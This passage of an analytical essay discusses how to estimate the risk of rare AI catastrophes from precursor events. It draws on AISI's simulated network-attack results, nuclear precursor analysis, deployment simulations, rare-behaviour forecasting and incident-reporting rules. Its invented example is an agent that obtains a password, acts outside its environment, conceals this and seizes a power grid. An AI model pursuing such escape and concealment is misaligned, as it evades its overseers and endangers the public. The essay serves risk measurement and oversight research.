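Alternatively, the models may have helped people start but not finish. The model group first requested DNA assembly materials sooner than the other group, but requested the correct materials at a similar rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the model group's confidence in its tools fell over the eight weeks. The models may also have mainly helped people work faster, in which case a longer trial could turn the lead into more completions or let the other group catch up.

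The early steps make some benefit look more likely than the main outcome alone does, but the trial doesn't show whether that benefit extends to the final steps. The pooled interval is more useful as an upper limit, because it is evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models made novices, say, five times as likely to succeed at a typical task. Hong and colleagues warn against using that limit as a worst case for later models or more skilled users.

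### Thirty-two steps through a simulated network

Some doubts about the trial would be easier to settle with AI models, which can repeat the whole task many times. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Attacking it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to complete control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The testers give the model initial access and tell it to attack. The network has no active defenders.

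AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first full completions, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got halfway on average and never finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish, with 2 completions in 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* puts its average at around 22 steps, level with Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported three completions for GPT-5.5 and six for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

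| Model | Results reported | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | By May 2026 | About 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Not stated | 6 of 10 |

The models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so these averages depend on the limit and don't show the most the models can do.

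The completion counts are imprecise because they come from only ten attempts. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The newer version also finished a second simulated network that no model had finished before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

### Did average progress predict the first completion?

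Suppose an analyst in March 2026 had known only that the best model averaged 16 steps. The simplest forecast assumes that every step is equally hard and that an attempt ends at its first failure. If *q* is the probability of passing a step, the average number of steps passed is *q* + *q*² + … + *q*³², and the probability of finishing all 32 is *q*³². An average of 16 implies that *q* is about 0.953, which gives a 22% chance of finishing.

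By this forecast, Opus 4.6 should have finished about two of its ten attempts. It finished none, which would happen about 9% of the time if the forecast were right. For an average of 22 steps, the same calculation gives a 46% chance of finishing, but Mythos Preview finished 3 in 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 2 or 3. Any one of these gaps could be luck, but all three models finished less often than forecast, so the later steps are probably somewhat harder than the early ones.

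So the average would have been a fair warning that completion was within reach, if the analyst assumed that no single step was a serious barrier. Without that assumption, it gives very little information. An average of 16 could mean that every attempt stops at step 16 and none will ever finish, or that half the attempts finish and the other half fail immediately.

The rise from 16 to 22 steps is also less informative than it looks, because the average includes the completed attempts. Three completions, at 32 steps each, account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18, two more than Opus 4.6. About 70% of the increase therefore came from the completions that an analyst would have wanted it to predict. Those completions came when the average was only 22, so anyone who waited for it to approach 32 before expecting a success would have been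 far too late.

Early progress could also mislead analysts who compare models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, tested GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11. It then stalled and finished about level with the older Claude Opus 4.5. An analyst who counted only the first 11 steps would have rated it as highly as Opus 4.6. AISI adds that the record of steps alone cannot show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

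A poor result at an early step can be just as misleading. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on the second simulated network, which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office computers that come first, so the test provided no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. About a month later, the newer version completed the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts.

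Forecasts from shorter tasks did no better. AISI also measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models complete 80% of the time, based on how long an expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The shorter tasks provided much more data than the simulated networks, which made the forecasts more precise, but they were still too low.

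### Less noise does not mean more validity

Ten attempts at a hard task give a noisy completion rate, so researchers might measure how an agent works instead of whether it succeeds. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared the noise in these two kinds of measure. They studied seven methods for improving an agent by rewriting its instructions, memory or supporting software, and ran the resulting agents many times on the same tasks.

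An agent can check its own work with commands, such as running a test after editing a file. The process measure was the share of these commands whose output would let the agent notice a failure. Across the original agent and the seven methods, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the variance of this share between repeated runs was 13 to 57 times smaller than the variance of the final pass or fail, so its standard deviation was about 3.6 to 7.5 times smaller.

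Part of this is arithmetic. A final result can only be zero or one, while the share averages over all the checks in a run, so chance differences partly cancel. Low noise alone does not make a measure useful, since a measure that never changed would have no noise.

The process measure's lower noise helps only if the measure also changes when the success rate does. The number of runs needed to detect a change depends on the variance divided by the square of the change. If its variance is 57 times smaller, the process measure needs fewer runs as long as it moves by at least one percentage point for every 7.5-point change in the success rate. If its variance is 13 times smaller, it has to move by at least one point for every 3.6-point change. We can't infer from the noise ratios whether it moves that much, or even in the right direction.

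Zeng and colleagues found that one of the methods, when used with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, cut by 18 percentage points the share of file edits that the agent immediately checked. The success rate did not detectably change. Either the lost checks had done little good, or losing them lowered the success rate by too little to distinguish from noise. A more precise count of checks would not show which explanation is right. The biology trial left the same two possibilities open.

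More information about the intermediate steps doesn't guarantee a better judgment. Zeng and colleagues asked a language model to read complete records of agents' work, without the final results, and judge which of two sets of instructions was better. Depending on the format, it was right 45% to 49% of the time, which is close to chance. Judging by a single final result was also close to chance, at 49.7%. But when they averaged 16 runs of the final test for each candidate instead of using one, the finished agents' average score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%. Repeating a noisy but valid measure therefore helped, although it took 16 times as many test runs.

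A precise measure can also be easier to exploit. The largest improvements in Zeng and colleagues' study came mostly from quirks in the grading, such as giving credit for only one answer format. After they repaired the grading, the median improvement fell from 17.6 percentage points to 0.8. They argue that the methods found these shortcuts because the gains were large enough to stand out from the noise. Choosing agents by a low-noise process measure would carry the same risk as training against an early step. Zeng and colleagues call their process measure "a diagnostic, not a selector" because an agent that passes more checks may not solve more tasks.

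## Can early and late events in the same records be combined?

Counting only one step seems to waste most of the record. In a million sessions of the five-step agent, an analyst who counts at step 4 uses about ten events and ignores thousands of earlier ones. The obvious remedy is to measure every link from the counts and multiply the results. With *n*₁ to *n*₅ for the numbers of sessions that reached each step, the reach rate of step 5 comes out as

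(*n*₁/*N*) × (*n*₂/*n*₁) × (*n*₃/*n*₂) × (*n*₄/*n*₃) × (*n*₅/*n*₄) = *n*₅/*N*

When the fractions of sessions continuing from each step to the next are multiplied, every count except the last cancels. Suppose 10,030, 980, 104, 12 and 2 of a million sessions reached the five steps. The product is 2 in a million, which the analyst could have found by counting only at step 5. The log error is also the same, about 0.7. The early counts give very precise estimates of the early fractions, but the least precise fraction dominates the error of the product, and here that fraction is 2 sessions out of 12.

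The early counts help only if the analyst adds knowledge or an assumption about the links that isn't in the record. For example, if all four links between the steps were assumed equal, the analyst could pool about 1,111 passages from one step to the next out of 11,110 attempts, and the log error of step 5's reach rate would fall from 1 to about 0.11. All of that gain comes from the assumption, and a similar assumption made the estimate 58 times too low in the mixture of accidental and deliberate sessions.

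### Adding judgment to the counts

An analyst who counts at one step uses expert judgment for the links after it and ignores what the experts think about the links before it. A Bayesian combination uses both judgment and counts for every link. It starts from the judged value and moves it towards the observed one, by an amount that depends on how precise each of them is. If their errors are independent, then on the logarithmic scale

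1 / (combined variance) = 1 / (judged variance) + 1 / (counted variance)

With a log error of 0.8, the judged variance of a link is 0.64. The counted variance of the link from step *k* to the next is roughly 1/*n*ₖ₊₁ − 1/*n*ₖ. The table uses the counts expected from a million sessions.

| Factor | Counted variance | Weight of the judgment | Combined variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach rate of step 1 | 0.0001 | – | 0.0001 |
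| Link from step 1 to 2 | 0.0009 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| Link from step 2 to 3 | 0.009 | 1% | 0.009 |
| Link from step 3 to 4 | 0.09 | 12% | 0.079 |
| Link from step 4 to 5 | 0.9 | 58% | 0.374 |
| Link from step 5 to catastrophe | No data | 100% | 0.64 |

The combined variances add up to 1.10, which gives a total log error of about 1.05, compared with 1.17 for the best single step. The 95% range shrinks from a factor of 10 either way to a factor of 8. The analyst would need about 2.2 million sessions to get the same precision from step 5 alone.

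The improvement is small, and nearly all of it comes from the link between steps 4 and 5. A judgment with a log error of 0.8 provides about as much information as 1.6 observed events (1/0.8²). That is negligible compared with the thousand sessions that pass from step 1 to step 2, but more than the single session expected to pass from step 4 to step 5.

The combination also works when the count is zero, but the error formula for a single step doesn't. Suppose the experts' view of the link from step 4 is equivalent to having seen 2 of 20 sessions go further. If ten real sessions then reach step 4 and none goes further, the analyst adds the two sets of counts and gets 2 in 30, so the estimate falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 15. If three of the ten go further, the estimate rises to 5 in 30, or 1 in 6.

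A bad judgment biases the estimate more where there are few data. If the experts put the link from step 4 at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10, a typical record will correct only part of the error, and the final estimate will still be too low by a factor of about four. The same mistake about the link from step 1 would have no visible effect.

More sessions can't bring the total log error below 0.8, because no session has ever passed the last link. Ten times as many sessions would reduce the total to about 0.85. Halving the log error of the last link would reduce it slightly further, to 0.79, with no new sessions. For the invented agent, that would mean studying what an intruder with full control of a power grid could do and how quickly the grid's engineers could take control back.

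The floor of 0.8 holds if the experts' errors on different links are independent. If the experts tend to err in the same direction across links, the early counts become more useful because they reveal that bias. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, knowing three of the earlier links exactly would reduce the log error of the last link from 0.8 to about 0.63. But experts who are biased about how agents find passwords may not have the same bias about how power grids fail, and the record can't show whether the correction carries over.

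### Borrowing from other agents and discounting tests

Records of other agents can replace some of the expert judgment. Suppose a developer has measured the link from step 4 to step 5 in five earlier agents, with about ten passages in each, and the link's logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5 between agents. The variance of the measured average is then about (0.25 + 0.1)/5 = 0.07, and a new agent's link varies around the true average with a variance of 0.25. These sum to 0.32, so the developer can estimate the new agent's link with a log error of about 0.57 before that agent has run. Using this estimate instead of the experts', which has a log error of 0.8, reduces the total log error from 1.05 to 0.98.

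If the standard deviation between agents were 1 instead of 0.5, the earlier agents would predict the new link only to within a log error of 1.1, which is larger than the experts' error. This method is the partial pooling that the biology researchers applied to their tasks, and it has the same weakness: five agents are too few to measure the variation between them well.

Tests and older data need discounting because they come from a different population of sessions. One way to discount tests is to count each run as a fraction of a real session. At a weight of one tenth, 30 passages in 100 test runs count as 3 in 10. This is reasonable for a small test, but 10,000 test runs would count as 1,000 real sessions and outweigh all other evidence, even though the reason for distrusting them would be just as strong.

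It is safer to add a separate variance for the difference between tests and real use. If test results typically differ from real ones by a factor of two, this adds a log error of 0.7 that more test runs cannot reduce. Neither method corrects for bias in a known direction, so the analyst also has to shift the estimate.

Williams and colleagues provide rare evidence of how much to discount older records. They forecast rates of misbehaviour for OpenAI's models from the company's own recent traffic and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts from recent traffic were off by an average factor of 1.75, and those from WildChat by 2.44. If we weight each forecast by the inverse square of the logarithm of its error, a WildChat forecast gets roughly 40% of the weight of one from recent traffic, even though it used 100,000 conversations for each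 model.

### Weighting near-accidents at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has combined early and late events since 1979, when it set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme shortly after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, traces the idea to a committee that reviewed the first full risk study of commercial reactors and recommended in 1978 using that study's methods to analyse precursors as they occurred.

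Analysts weight each event by the probability that it would have led to core damage. They calculate this from an *event tree*, a diagram that shows what could happen after an initial fault, such as whether the remaining safety systems work and whether the operators recover in time, and gives each branch a probability. When an inspection finds a hidden fault, such as a backup pump that would not have started, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* lists both measures.

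The first analysts used one set of trees for each of the two American reactor types, covering four initial faults. They calculated the branch probabilities by dividing the number of times a safety function had failed by an estimate of how often it had been needed, in tests and in real events. They reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors.

Adding up the weights gives the expected number of core damage accidents, and dividing that by the years of reactor operation gives a frequency. The frequency was 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979 and, using the same process, 0.16 for 1980 and 1981, about a fourteenth as high. The number of precursors per year hadn't fallen (169 in eleven years, then 58 in two), so a simple count would have missed the improvement. Sattison attributes the improvement to more reliable systems, additional protection and fewer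 faults that affected several systems at once.

The large number of precursors adds less precision than it seems to. Of the 63 precursors in 1985, one had a weight between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, another had a weight between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the rest had lower weights. If each weight sits at the same relative point in its range, the most serious event makes up about 84% of the year's total. The weighted sum of all 63 events is then about as precise as a count of 1.4 events.

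The programme also had to decide how far to pool data from different plants. Sattison explains that if a model is too specific to one plant, there are too few data to evaluate events with confidence, but if it is too general, analysts can learn little from the data. The programme moved from models of two reactor types to models of seven plant classes in the mid-1980s, and in 1994 to 75 plant-specific models covering more than 100 reactors.

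Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, argue for pooling again because most reactors belong to one generation, come from a few manufacturers and face similar dangers. Approximate weights should therefore be good enough to estimate the overall risk. They count five core damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 0.33 per 1,000 reactor-years, with a 95% range from 0.1 to 1. Five accidents are too few to show how the risk has changed, so they use the American precursors. From these they estimate that the risk fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to below 0.1 per 1,000 reactor-years.

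This agrees with the predictions of the plants' own risk models, but it is only partly an independent check, because the weights come from models of the same kind. Wheatley and colleagues also cite a finding that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010. An AI developer would have even less basis for setting weights, since nobody has a tested event tree for an agent.

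### Adding up the same risk several times

The weighted sum can be far too high even when every weight is right. Suppose an analyst weights each session in the invented chain by the continuation probability of the furthest step it reached. The expected results for a million sessions are as follows.

| Furthest point reached | Sessions | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 9,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009 |
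| Step 2 | 900 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.009 |
| Step 3 | 90 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.009 |
| Step 4 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 |
| Step 5 | 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 0.0099 |
| Catastrophe | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 0.0559 |

The true expected number of catastrophes is 0.01, so the total is about 5.6 times too high. Each row alone is a good estimate of the whole risk, but the analyst has added six of them.

The mistake is to weight each session by the furthest step it reached. A session that has just reached step 3 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, but once the analyst knows that it stopped there, its chance is zero. Giving it a weight of 1 in 10,000 would be right only if the sessions that went on to step 4 got the same weight, but the analyst has given those a higher one.

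The nuclear weights can have the same problem. A loss of outside power gets one weight, a loss of power followed by a failed generator gets a higher one, and the sum includes both. Wheatley and colleagues point out that, in an extreme case, the NRC gave Three Mile Island a weight of 1 because the core was damaged. They object that the valve that stuck open could have closed, so the same circumstances would not always have led to damage. Suppose each event has a probability *c* of becoming an accident. If events that stop short get a weight of *c* and accidents get a weight of 1, the expected contribution of each event is *c*(1 − *c*) + *c*, which is nearly twice *c* when *c* is small.

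In that case, the correction is to give the accident the same conditional probability as a similar event that ended well. More generally, the analyst can choose the point at which to weigh events without looking at how they ended. For example, every session that reaches step 4 could get a weight of 1 in 1,000, whatever happens next. Ten such sessions then contribute 0.01, which is correct, but the estimate again comes from a single step.

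Dividing the total by 5.6 would also work in this example, but the divisor depends on how many steps the analyst divides the path into. Describing the same path in ten steps would give a higher total from the same sessions. Averaging the rows instead of adding them avoids this problem. The Bayesian combination improves on averaging because it uses a session's result at each link only to update the estimate for that link, and multiplies the estimates once at the end.

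Adding is still right for separate routes to the harm, as long as an event involving two of them counts only once. In Wheatley and colleagues' formula, each accident sequence requires its own initial condition, so a broken steam pipe and a loss of outside power can both contribute to the sum.

### Forecasting reach rates before release

Combining early and late events for a new AI model requires an estimate of the reach rate before anyone has used the model. OpenAI's deployment simulation, in which the new model continues conversations that people had with an older one, can provide this estimate for fairly common steps. Williams and colleagues compared forecast and real rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in each of three releases. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

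The correlation makes the method look better than it is, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, a forecast that assumed no change since the previous model did about as well as the simulation. The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better. It was more useful when rates had changed substantially. Rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the simulation beat the no-change forecast for 8 of these. Across the releases, it predicted the direction of such changes 84% of the time.

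The simulation measures changes less precisely when rates are low. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the real rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies, but the simulated rate rose only from 0.8 to 1.3. The researchers can be confident of finding a new kind of misbehaviour only if it is more common still. In a sample of about 700,000 replies, they could rule out only new kinds that occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. In the invented chain, the simulation could measure the first three steps well and step 4 with difficulty, but it could not measure step 5.

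The largest errors remained when GPT-5.4 continued conversations from its own release, so changes in users' requests were not the main cause. With a fully realistic environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. OpenAI has since changed the part of the system it suspects caused most of the mismatch.

A harder problem is that the method simulates only the next reply. The researchers can observe a new agent at step 4 only in sessions where the old agent has already reached step 3. If the old agent almost never acted outside its environment, they will have almost no sessions in which to test whether the new agent would conceal such an action.

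Longer simulations would help, but an agent's actions change files and other systems, and letting an untested model act on real ones could cause the harm the researchers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 sessions of programming work by OpenAI employees. When that model could draw on the original session, the code and records of earlier tool responses, a model asked to pick the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing. Without those materials, the judging model chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the sessions look real, but weaker evidence that rare steps occur in them at the right rate.

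### Judging the links

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, set out a procedure for estimating the links. They have tested it mainly on cyberattacks in which criminals or states use a language model. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of links like those in the invented chain.

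Experts first estimate what each probability would be without AI, using historical cases where they can. They then estimate how likely the attacker is to complete a given step if a model can solve a particular test task but nothing harder. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. One complete model can take up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also ask a language model to answer in the roles of five invented specialists.

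They combine the answers by drawing thousands of random values from the distributions and multiplying the values within each draw. All the values in a draw come from the same expert, which preserves that expert's general optimism or pessimism. Suppose one expert puts each of four links at 1 in 20 and another puts each at 1 in 5. Their products are about 1 in 160,000 and 1 in 625, and the average of the two is about 1 in 1,250. If the analyst averaged the experts' answers for each link first, the product would be about 1 in 4,100, less than a third as high. Averaging first would also hide that the experts' products differ by a factor of 256.

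The procedure has had little testing against actual events. In one check, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. In another, the simulated specialists gave similar answers when the questions used two different tests of similar skills. These checks show that the expert found the original values more plausible and that the simulated answers were consistent, but they don't show that the probabilities were accurate.

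Murray and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that no route outside the model can succeed. They warn that their three-value estimates probably understate risks in which a few rare cases cause most of the damage. Anyone estimating the risk of catastrophe would have to address both problems, since unknown routes and rare extremes may make up much of that risk.

The method could easily use counts. Murray and colleagues describe each probability with a beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of past successes and failures. An analyst can therefore update the distribution by adding the observed successes and failures, as in the example of 2 passages in 20. Murray and colleagues use test scores instead because reports of real AI incidents are still too scarce.

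### An extrapolation that can be checked

Forecasts of rare behaviours can sometimes be checked, unlike judgements about how an event is linked to catastrophe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict what would happen in tens of thousands of requests from tests on a thousand or fewer. A request that the model refuses may still have a small chance of producing the harmful answer, and they measure this chance for every test request, even if the answer never appears.

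They then look at the most dangerous requests. In their data, the logarithm of the worst request's chance of producing the harmful answer shrinks by a roughly constant ratio with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 1 in 10⁶ chance, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a ratio of two thirds. Applying the same ratio again, the method predicts exponents of about 2.7 for the worst request in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, or chances of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60.

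Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest chances in each test and compared the forecasts with results from up to 90,000 requests. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 put the chance for the worst request within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. For the share of requests likely to produce dangerous chemical or biological information, the average error was a factor of about six to seven. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of at least a factor of 2,000, so a curve that fits typical requests well can be very wrong about extreme ones.

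An average error of a factor of six or seven is still large. Its natural logarithm is at least 1.75, about the same as the total error from five judged links in the invented chain. But researchers measured this error by running the larger test, whereas the 0.8 for each judged link is only an assumption.

This kind of forecast extends the measurement of one behaviour to more requests, as the traffic researchers' curves extend from close calls to crashes. It could improve the estimated reach rate of step 4 or 5, but not the estimate of what happens after that step. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, and did not study what happens when users change how they use a model. They tested forecasts over at most three powers of ten. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

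### What incident records would need to contain

Most current rules on AI incidents would leave out the events that these calculations need. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which it defines mainly by harm that has already happened. An agent obtaining a password, leaving its environment and concealing this would not count as a serious incident if nobody was harmed.

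California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, covers one kind of event that occurs before any harm. Developers must report when a model, outside a test, uses deception to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This is close to step 4 of the invented chain. Steps 1 to 3 would count only if they involved such deception. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

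*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a broader rule. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write an argument that the model does not threaten national security. It would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument, including near misses, as in aviation and nuclear power. If the developer had claimed that the agent could not leave its environment, it would have to report an agent reaching step 3 even if no harm followed. But the rule covers only steps that the developer thought to make claims about, and reports of exceptions don't show how many sessions went as expected.

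To estimate a reach rate, analysts need the total number of sessions of the same kind, which incident reports usually lack. To estimate a link, they also need the number of sessions that reached a step and went no further. For example, a useful record might show that one version of an agent ran 400,000 office sessions in a month and acted outside its environment in 38 of them. It would also show that a network filter stopped 30 of those 38, the agent stopped on its own in 5, and it went on to conceal what it had done in the other 3. Analysts could not estimate the reach rate or the link from a report that covered only those last 3 sessions.

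The record should also state how each event was detected. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors found the rest. An analyst with only the monitors' alarms would have missed more than a third of the known incidents. Checking a random sample of sessions without alarms would help estimate how many other incidents nobody noticed.

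Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated failures with the same cause count as one incident or many. For these estimates, the record could keep every session but mark those that share a cause, such as a faulty update or a single evaluation. A hundred sessions affected by one faulty update may provide a lot of evidence about what happens after the fault, but they are only one observation of how often such faults occur.

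The NRC had an advantage because the law already required plants to report such events in a standard format, and its inspectors worked at every plant. Even so, most reports are of little use for estimating the risk of core damage. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, records that analysts screened out 141 of the 165 reports from 2024 and examined the other 24 as possible precursors. The screening criteria and risk models also changed over the years, and Sattison concludes that the programme's reports can't be used to determine overall trends in risk. An AI developer that changes its detector or its definition of a step could avoid this problem by also applying the new version to a sample of old sessions.

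## Can tests started from intermediate steps reach the late ones?

A developer's records contain a late step only if some session got that far. In a test, researchers can start the agent in a *prepared state*, as if it had already passed the earlier milestones. For example, they can give it a simulated company network in which it already holds a password it should not have, and see what it does next. An *end-to-end run* starts from the beginning of the task.

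### Why precision improves

Suppose a task has five milestones, and the agent has a 0.1 probability of passing each one after passing the one before. It then finishes the task 1 time in 100,000. If testers make 1,000 attempts at each milestone, about 100 will succeed, and each estimated probability will have a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. The five variances add up to 0.045, so the product of the five estimates has a relative standard error of about 21%. To get the same precision from end-to-end runs, the testers would need 1/(0.00001 × 0.045), or about 2.2 million, of them.

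The saving comes mostly from choosing how many attempts to make at each milestone, and only a little from shorter runs. Nine out of ten end-to-end runs stop at the first milestone, so an average run attempts only 1.11 milestones. The 2.2 million runs would therefore make about 2.5 million attempts, compared with 5,000 from prepared states. Only about 220 of the 2.5 million would be at the last milestone, compared with 1,000 from prepared states. Records of real use can't provide this saving, because success at the earlier milestones determines how many sessions reach each later one.

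Testers can also get a more precise estimate by giving more runs to the milestones that the agent rarely passes. If all milestones take equally long, the best number of runs for each is proportional to √((1 − *p*)/*p*), where *p* is the chance of passing it. A milestone that the agent passes 1 time in 100 should get about ten times as many runs as one that it passes half the time. With 2,000 runs for these two milestones, splitting the runs this way gives a relative error of 24% in the estimated chance of passing both, compared with 32% for an equal split. If no run passes a milestone, the testers get only an upper limit on the chance of passing it.

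How much this helps in estimating real risk depends on the *transport assumption* that probabilities measured in tests also hold, or are upper limits, in real use. For the five-step agent, a million real sessions are expected to contain only one passage from step 4 to step 5. A thousand runs from a prepared state at step 4 would measure the probability of that passage to within about 10% in the test. But if tests typically differ from real use by a factor of two, adding this result to the Bayesian combination of judgment and counts lowers the total log error only from 1.05 to 0.97.

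A test of the last link would help more, because no real session has passed it. Suppose testers simulate a power grid, including the engineers trying to regain control of it, and this simulation is also typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors of the two tests are independent, the total log error falls to about 0.76. Collecting more real sessions alone could not reduce it below 0.8.

### Splitting a rare event into levels

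Engineers and physicists have long used intermediate starting points in computer simulations. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to *multilevel splitting*, a method for processes whose future depends only on their present state. Applied to an agent, it works as follows:

1. Run the agent 1,000 times from the beginning. Whenever a run passes the first milestone, save its complete state, including the transcript, the files and the condition of every simulated system.
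2. Start 1,000 new runs, each from a saved state chosen at random.
3. Save the states of the runs that pass the second milestone, and continue in the same way to the last.
4. Multiply the shares of runs that passed each milestone.

Several runs can start from the same saved state because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so they soon diverge.

*Subset simulation* applies the same idea to events that don't unfold in steps. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, explains that Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed it to estimate how often earthquakes would cause tall buildings and bridges to fail. Suppose a building fails if its roof moves more than a certain distance. An engineer can estimate the probability in four steps:

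1. Simulate 1,000 random earthquakes, sort them by how far the roof moves, and set the first level halfway between the 100th and 101st largest movements. A tenth of the earthquakes now lie above this level.
2. Keep those 100 and generate 900 more by making small random changes to them, rejecting any change that takes the movement back below the level.
3. Set the second level so that a tenth of the new 1,000 lie above it, and repeat.
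4. Stop when at least a tenth of the current earthquakes cause failure.

After *L* levels, with *n*_F failures among the last *n* earthquakes, the estimate is

*p* ≈ 0.1ᴸ × *n*_F / *n*

Zuev tests this on a simple problem with a known answer, in which the sum of two random numbers exceeds a threshold with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Direct simulation would need ten billion samples to produce one such event on average. The method used nine levels and 9,100 samples, and its estimate of 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰ was 58% too high. Independent samples would give a typical error of about 29%, but each altered sample resembles the one it came from and so adds less information.

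When the levels are far apart, few samples get from one to the next, so the estimate of each share is imprecise. Moving the levels closer together makes each estimate more precise but adds more shares to estimate. The table shows how many samples would be needed to estimate a probability of one in a million with a relative error of 20%, assuming the samples are independent.

| Chance of passing each level | Number of levels | Samples needed in total |
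|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 8.6 | 7,400 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 8,100 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 100,000 |
| One in a million (direct simulation) | 1 | 25,000,000 |

The best value under this assumption is about 0.2, but 0.1 needs only 10% more samples. Zuev reports that Au and Beck found 0.1 efficient and that later studies of the method's error confirmed that it is nearly optimal.

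People who test agents have less freedom in choosing steps, because milestones are distinct events rather than points on a scale. They can still try to split a milestone that the agent passes only 1 time in 1,000 by looking for a checkpoint within it, or merge two milestones that it nearly always passes.

### What a prepared state can leave out

Testers can write a correct solution to the early part of the task and start every run from there, instead of saving states from the agent's own runs. This is simpler, and it works even if the agent has never passed the early milestones. But these runs lack the history a real session would have at that point, and that history may affect what happens next.

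In the earlier mixture of accidental and deliberate sessions, 0.1% of the sessions at step 1 were deliberate, compared with 42% of those at step 4. If testers placed a fresh agent at step 4, it would be deliberate only 0.1% of the time, so they would measure the probability of passing that step as about 0.10 instead of 0.44. If they tested every step with fresh agents, they would underestimate the probability of the final harm by a factor of 58, however many runs they made.

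Saved states preserve the mixture if they include whatever makes a session deliberate, such as a plan in the transcript. But 1,000 sessions at step 1 would contain only one deliberate session on average, and there is about a 40% chance that none would survive to the next step. In that case, every later link would be estimated at 0.1, and the overall estimate would be 60 times too low. The method is right on average only because other repetitions would save two or three deliberate sessions and overestimate the risk. Splitting therefore makes a rare step easier to measure, but it does not reliably find a rare kind of session missing from the first sample.

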